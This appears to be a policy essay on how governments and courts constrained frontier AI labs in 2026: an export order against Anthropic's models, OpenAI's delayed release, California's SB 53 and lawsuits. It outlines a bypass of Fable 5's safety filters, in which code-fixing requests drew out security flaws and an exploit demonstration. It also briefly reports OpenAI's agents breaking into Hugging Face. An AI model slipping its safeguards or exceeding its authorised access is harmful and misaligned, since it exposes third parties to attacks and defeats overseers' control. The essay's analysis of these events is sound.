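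Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at the company who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

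Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

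Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, traces the letter's legal basis to a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and to a rule on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both were doubtful grounds for the order, which covered every foreigner, not just those from the listed countries. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

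### How dangerous the bypass was

The technique was largely to ask Fable 5 to fix a piece of code, which led it to identify security flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate.

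Fortune (2026) reported that officials heard the argument about other models that day and rejected it. They had some reason to, because Anthropic's comparison covered only what the technique had produced so far, and a variation might produce more. Bypassing Haiku 4.5's filters can expose only what Haiku 4.5 can do, whereas Fable 5's filters restricted a model that Anthropic considered better at hacking than all but the most skilled people. The officials had little time to find out how much the technique could expose. These reasons support a short pause to check, but the order had no end date.

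Anthropic may have made a bypass easier to find by deliberately setting Fable 5's filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. Suppose 10 kinds of security request are dangerous. If a lab blocks only those, a tester has to get a dangerous request through to report a bypass. If the lab also blocks 30 harmless kinds, getting one of those through is enough. Anthropic says that Amazon's technique got only harmless requests of this kind through, for routine defensive work, and that other public models would do the same work without a bypass.

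If that is right, a lab with looser filters would have given Amazon nothing to report. This is the best evidence from June that voluntary restraint exposed a lab to government action. But Anthropic had not promised perfect filters, and it warned at launch that people would probably find ways around them. The filters also made it possible to sell Fable 5 to the public, so Anthropic would hardly have been better off without them.

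### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick restored access to the models in two stages. On June 26 he allowed a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

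In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It said it would give government testers expanded early access to important models and their safeguards, notify officials quickly about serious bypasses, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a common industry standard.

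It had already trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often, so the settlement inconvenienced customers too.

The government had been testing Anthropic's models before release for nearly two years, so it is hard to tell how much of this was new. The bigger change was in enforcement, since Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments. Anthropic's promises to the public have never carried such a penalty, and the company can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy whenever it likes. The order also looks somewhat like a ratchet, because a lab that was already cooperating ended up owing more cooperation.

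### Security or punishment

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers saw the order as further punishment for the Pentagon dispute. The best evidence for this is that the government took no action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws. Several of the president's technology advisers had also attacked Anthropic in public. One of them, David Sacks, had accused it of "fear-mongering" to win favorable regulation, and he now defended the order.

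Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and so did a White House official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Those denials are weak evidence, because officials would have made them either way. The settlement terms are better evidence. For more than two weeks, just after Anthropic had filed to go public, the government controlled whether the company could sell its best product. If officials had wanted leverage in the Pentagon dispute, this was the time to demand that Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. None of the reported terms covers either, and Anthropic kept both limits. A secret concession is possible, since Lutnick did not say what the protocols would cover, but Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court months later.

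The warnings also came from companies rather than from officials looking for a pretext. One of those companies was Amazon, a business partner of Anthropic's, which sold the product and had little to gain from seeing it taken off the market.

The earlier quarrel may still have made the response harsher. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic first responded that the problem was "not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter, and said it had previously withdrawn a global telecom company's access to Mythos without any threat of export controls. With more trust on both sides, a phone call might have been enough in June too. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

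A third explanation is that officials believed what Anthropic had told them. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, said that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release". Anthropic had held back an earlier Mythos model in April because the model was so good at hacking, which made it awkward for the company to argue in June that the danger was small. A lab that explains its restraint by describing a danger also gives officials a reason to step in. But staying quiet would not have kept the danger secret for long, because British government testers were publishing their own results.

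### OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners before any wider release. This was the government's first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the strongest version as competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of writing attacks.

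| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Issued a legal order three days after release | Made a request before release |
| Stated concern | A bypass of the filters on a model skilled at hacking | Hacking ability similar to Mythos |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody | About 20 approved organizations |
| How long the public waited | June 12 to July 1 | June 26 to July 9 |
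| Company's reaction | Complied, but called the order a misunderstanding | Complied, but objected to the process as a long-term default |

The number of approved organizations comes from *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and the release date comes from Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

The government delayed OpenAI's model by 13 days, even though OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms and had no public quarrel with the administration. This is good evidence that a model's abilities are enough to attract pressure. OpenAI also gained little from its rival's trouble, since its new model reached the public eight days after Fable 5 came back.

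OpenAI did get gentler treatment. It kept selling its existing products and could prepare customers for a delay, while Anthropic had to withdraw a model people were already using. Timing explains some of the difference. OpenAI had been discussing its release with officials since before the order against Anthropic, so the officials could raise concerns before anyone depended on the model. But Anthropic had also worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so early cooperation did not guarantee an easy release.

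The two cases are also linked, because by late June OpenAI had seen what happened to a company that refused. According to The Information, Sam Altman told staff that complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

A capable model does not attract government pressure if the government has no easy way to apply it. The administration left open models out of its review framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). One policy adviser said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. The government can much more easily pressure American labs that control access to their own models, whatever safety commitments those labs have made.

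### A voluntary framework that may not be voluntary

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security on June 2, ten days before Lutnick's letter. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials.

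The 30 days come before the release to partners, so if the government used all of them and partners then had the model for two weeks, the public would wait about 44 days.

In the order, Trump explicitly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that he could not have created a licensing system through the order anyway, because he cited no law that would allow it and the courts would have quickly blocked the attempt.

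In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress nonetheless argues that the result is licensing in practice. He says that officials now set the standard, decide who gets early access and clear models for public release, and that the order against Anthropic was an implicit threat to any company that refused. His think tank often criticizes the administration, but he concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

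The argument depends on what a lab expects to happen if it refuses a request to delay. Suppose a delay costs $50 million and a forced withdrawal costs $400 million. A lab that cares only about money will accept the delay if it thinks refusing carries more than a one in eight chance of a forced withdrawal. Before June 12, it could reasonably have put that chance near zero. Afterward, it had an example of a forced withdrawal, which made a formally voluntary request much harder to decline.

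Outsiders can't easily check how much choice labs have, because the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. On September 9, advocacy groups asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown.

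One advantage of the framework for a careful lab is that it is no longer alone in restricting releases. Anthropic chose to limit a model to selected partners in April, and by late June OpenAI was doing the same with one of its own models at the government's request. But the lab also loses control over how long the restriction lasts and who gets access.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that companies building frontier models should have:

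1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also keep their models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls.
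4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

A shared promise can reduce the disadvantage of doing this work alone. OpenAI, for example, was already paying for extensive monitoring of its models, and its main American rivals have now promised monitoring too. But a rival could meet the accord's broad terms with a much cheaper system. As far as outsiders could tell, the companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments kept them very unevenly. The new accord improves on those commitments, and on the early Responsible Care program, by including outside auditors. Unlike the nuclear operators' program, however,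 it has no regulator to back it.

The accord also leaves out the promises that most disadvantage a lab that makes them alone. Its four layers set no point at which a company must stop training, which is why one race model predicts that the labs won't slow down. They also don't require a company to refuse any use. A lab that pauses for longer than its rivals, or turns down a military use they accept, is as exposed as it was before the accord. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese lab.

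Signing also does not protect a company from the government. The accord did not lift the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which the appeals court had upheld four days earlier.

The signatories left open the possibility of making the measures law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks treated the job as done, and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Sacks's view prevails, each company will have to trust that the other five are paying for the same controls.

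## When laws and lawsuits hold a lab to its own words

The White House accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. California's frontier AI law does set one, but it lets each company write most of the standard the state enforces. A lab can also be sued over a promise, either for deceptive business practices or by a funder who says the lab betrayed them.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier safety framework. Large developers are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights and how it manages the risks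 of using its own models internally. It need not cover models trained with fewer operations, however capable they are.

California does not specify where the thresholds should be or how strong the safeguards must be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the state trusts AI companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence because they have much of the relevant expertise, while public bodies get the power to check what the companies say.

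Under SB 53, a company can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance. Only the state attorney general can sue under the law, so a competitor can complain about a lab but cannot use SB 53 to take it to court.

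Late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every 18 hours, so a single fine would hardly deter it. But the law does not define what counts as one violation, and a long breach might count as several.

The law also lets companies change their commitments. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It can therefore remove a promise to pause, though it can't ignore the promise while it's still in the framework. Read literally, the law would let a company change its framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. It would still have to publish, by the day of release, a summary of the model's risks and of what it had done to follow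 the framework.

Outsiders will seldom see a breach inside a lab, so enforcement depends heavily on employees reporting it. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. Late amendments to the bill removed contractors from this protection.

They also narrowed the reporting rules so that companies must report some kinds of incidents only when they cause actual harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. For a loss of control, that threshold is death or bodily injury. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing this one. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, considers the veto a mistake.

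### New York and Europe

According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also rely on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's version, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. RAISE takes effect on January 1, 2027.

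The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act still binds companies that don't sign, including Meta, which refused in 2025.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
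|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

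For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. The code also specifies more of what a framework must contain than California's law does. Signatories must assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. A company therefore has more room in California to reduce its legal exposure by promising little.

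### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classified as having "High" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* called for safeguards against such a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

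OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work independently for long periods, but the company said it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

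The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has apparently announced no action on the complaint since.

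Ambiguity helps a lab in a case like this, but good faith may not be enough to protect it. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The law has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, an honest mistake could excuse OpenAI for saying it had complied, but not for releasing the model without the safeguards.

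The promise caused this complaint, since the Midas Project would have had nothing to cite if the framework had never mentioned those safeguards. So far, the known harm to OpenAI is some bad publicity.

Officials also have reasons other than broken promises to scrutinize labs. In September 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, and called this a top priority (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). He mentioned the attack on Hugging Face, which would have worried him whatever was in OpenAI's framework. Cheng also connects the scrutiny to the companies' own safety warnings.

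### When a broken promise counts as deception

American consumer law covered false promises before any state regulated frontier AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. The commission has often used this power against companies that broke published privacy promises. Facebook settled such a case in 2011, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement. Most states have similar laws.

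Authorities could easily bring a case against a lab that falsely claimed to test every model before release. A promise about future conduct is harder to challenge. If a lab sincerely intended to pause and openly changed its policy two years later, its statement may have been true when made. The authorities would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, most of whom have probably never read a safety framework.

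The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, accusing them of knowing that ChatGPT was dangerous. The state wants a court to stop the practices it objects to and hold Altman personally liable. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) listed the suit among developments up to mid-June. Florida's central complaint is harm to people who use the product, and a state could bring that kind of case against a company that had never published a safety framework. No government seems to have sued a lab for breaking its own safety framework.

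A private citizen has sued OpenAI in Hawaii, asking for a pause on its products in the state until the company takes safety measures it has itself called necessary. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff's article in Scientific American, says these measures include following OpenAI's own published framework and restoring an earlier pledge to spend 20 percent of its resources on safety research. One legal ground is public nuisance, which normally covers things like pollution. A court would have to extend it far beyond that to enforce a corporate policy.

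### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

A competitor can sue a lab over its founding promises, as Elon Musk did with OpenAI. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. His main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and he also accused Microsoft of helping.

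Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and undo OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Any damages would have gone to charity, so the main benefit to his own company, xAI, would have been the disruption of a stronger rival.

In May 2026 nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, and he filed the federal case in August 2024. OpenAI argued that the deadline had passed, because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and it set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not clear to him, until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed its cap on profits.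 The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reports that the judge had twice refused to end the case on this ground, leaving the jury to decide which timeline was right.

A lab that loosens a promise in small steps could benefit from the same defense, because the first step may give a plaintiff little to complain about and the deadline to sue may pass before the last.

According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors never considered OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself acted unfairly by hiring away its staff to build a competitor. The verdict therefore does not show whether he was defending a charity or attacking a rival. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026) says legal observers thought the case still raised major questions about founders' promises. Fortune reported that Musk said he would appeal, although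 the judge suggested he would struggle.

No reliable public figure exists for what the case cost OpenAI. It lasted more than two years, counting an earlier suit in state court, and ended in a three-week trial. The threat of a large judgment probably cost the company more than its legal fees did. If investors saw even a 1 percent chance of a $150 billion judgment, the expected loss was $1.5 billion. Fortune noted that the verdict could clear the way for OpenAI to go public. But the case did not stop the company's restructuring. The judge refused to block an early version of the plan, and OpenAI completed a revised one in October 2025.

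Musk could sue OpenAI over its nonprofit promise because he had been a donor, and few competitors could do the same. In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) says the judge dismissed the claims he brought on behalf of the nonprofit because he had no standing to represent it. She also dismissed his false advertising claim, which an ordinary rival would be more likely to bring. Google or Meta would have had a much weaker case over the same promises. Nobody donates to a lab in return for a pause trigger, so breaking that kind of commitment would not give a competitor the grounds Musk had.

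### Whether labs will promise less

If the law punishes a lab for breaking its own promises, the lab can protect itself by making fewer of them. This incentive grows with the penalty. Suppose a lab is considering whether to promise 30 days of outside testing before every release. The promise would bring in $5 million of extra business, but the lab has a 10 percent chance of breaking it by accident. A $1 million fine would add an expected cost of $100,000, so the promise would still be worth making. A $600 million fine would raise the expected cost to $60 million, and the lab would not make the promise.

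On these numbers, California's fines will probably discourage few promises. Legal fees, bad publicity and the risk that a judge will read a loosely worded sentence strictly could still make a company's lawyers cautious.

The best evidence that labs respond this way is the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". Anthropic can therefore depart from its scaling policy without automatically violating the framework that California requires. The Midas Project's accusation that OpenAI broke the law depended on treating OpenAI's main safety policy as the legally binding one.

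Anthropic gives a different reason for the separation, which is that it wanted to keep its scaling policy focused on the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, instead of expanding it to cover every legal obligation. SB 53 has a lower threshold and counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Holden Karnofsky had also begun pushing for the rewrite months before California passed SB 53, which is evidence against the idea that the law caused the weaker promises. Anthropic may simply have seen less reason to put ambitious goals into a document that a state could enforce.

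The separation may protect Anthropic less than it seems to. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that the scaling policy qualifies as one, whatever Anthropic calls it. The ban on misleading statements also applies to anything a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document.

### Credibility and the burden on rivals

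Enforcement can also make a promise more valuable. Before 2026, customers who relied on a lab's framework had only the lab's reputation to go on. Now a lab that ignores its current framework risks being fined, sued by the state and reported by its own staff. In signaling theory terms, the law ties the lab's hands a little tighter. This makes promises about today's models more believable than promises about future ones, since the lab can still revise its framework before those arrive.

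SB 53 also requires every large competitor to follow its own framework, but a rival can comply by writing a much weaker one and following it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained that the law demands so little, since a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked for the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development, as well as monitoring. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI controls company. He thinks the change could create a "moat" around established labs, though he accepts that the protections may be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned a year earlier that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

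The $500 million revenue threshold would spare most small companies for now, so the extra cost would fall mainly on OpenAI's largest rivals.

SB 53 gives a lab little help against the federal government, though. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A Pentagon official who wanted a safeguard removed could write the removal into the contract, and the lab could not cite SB 53 as a reason to refuse. A stricter state law could have let the lab say that it was legally unable to comply, much as Schelling's house buyer could say that his bet prevented him from paying more.
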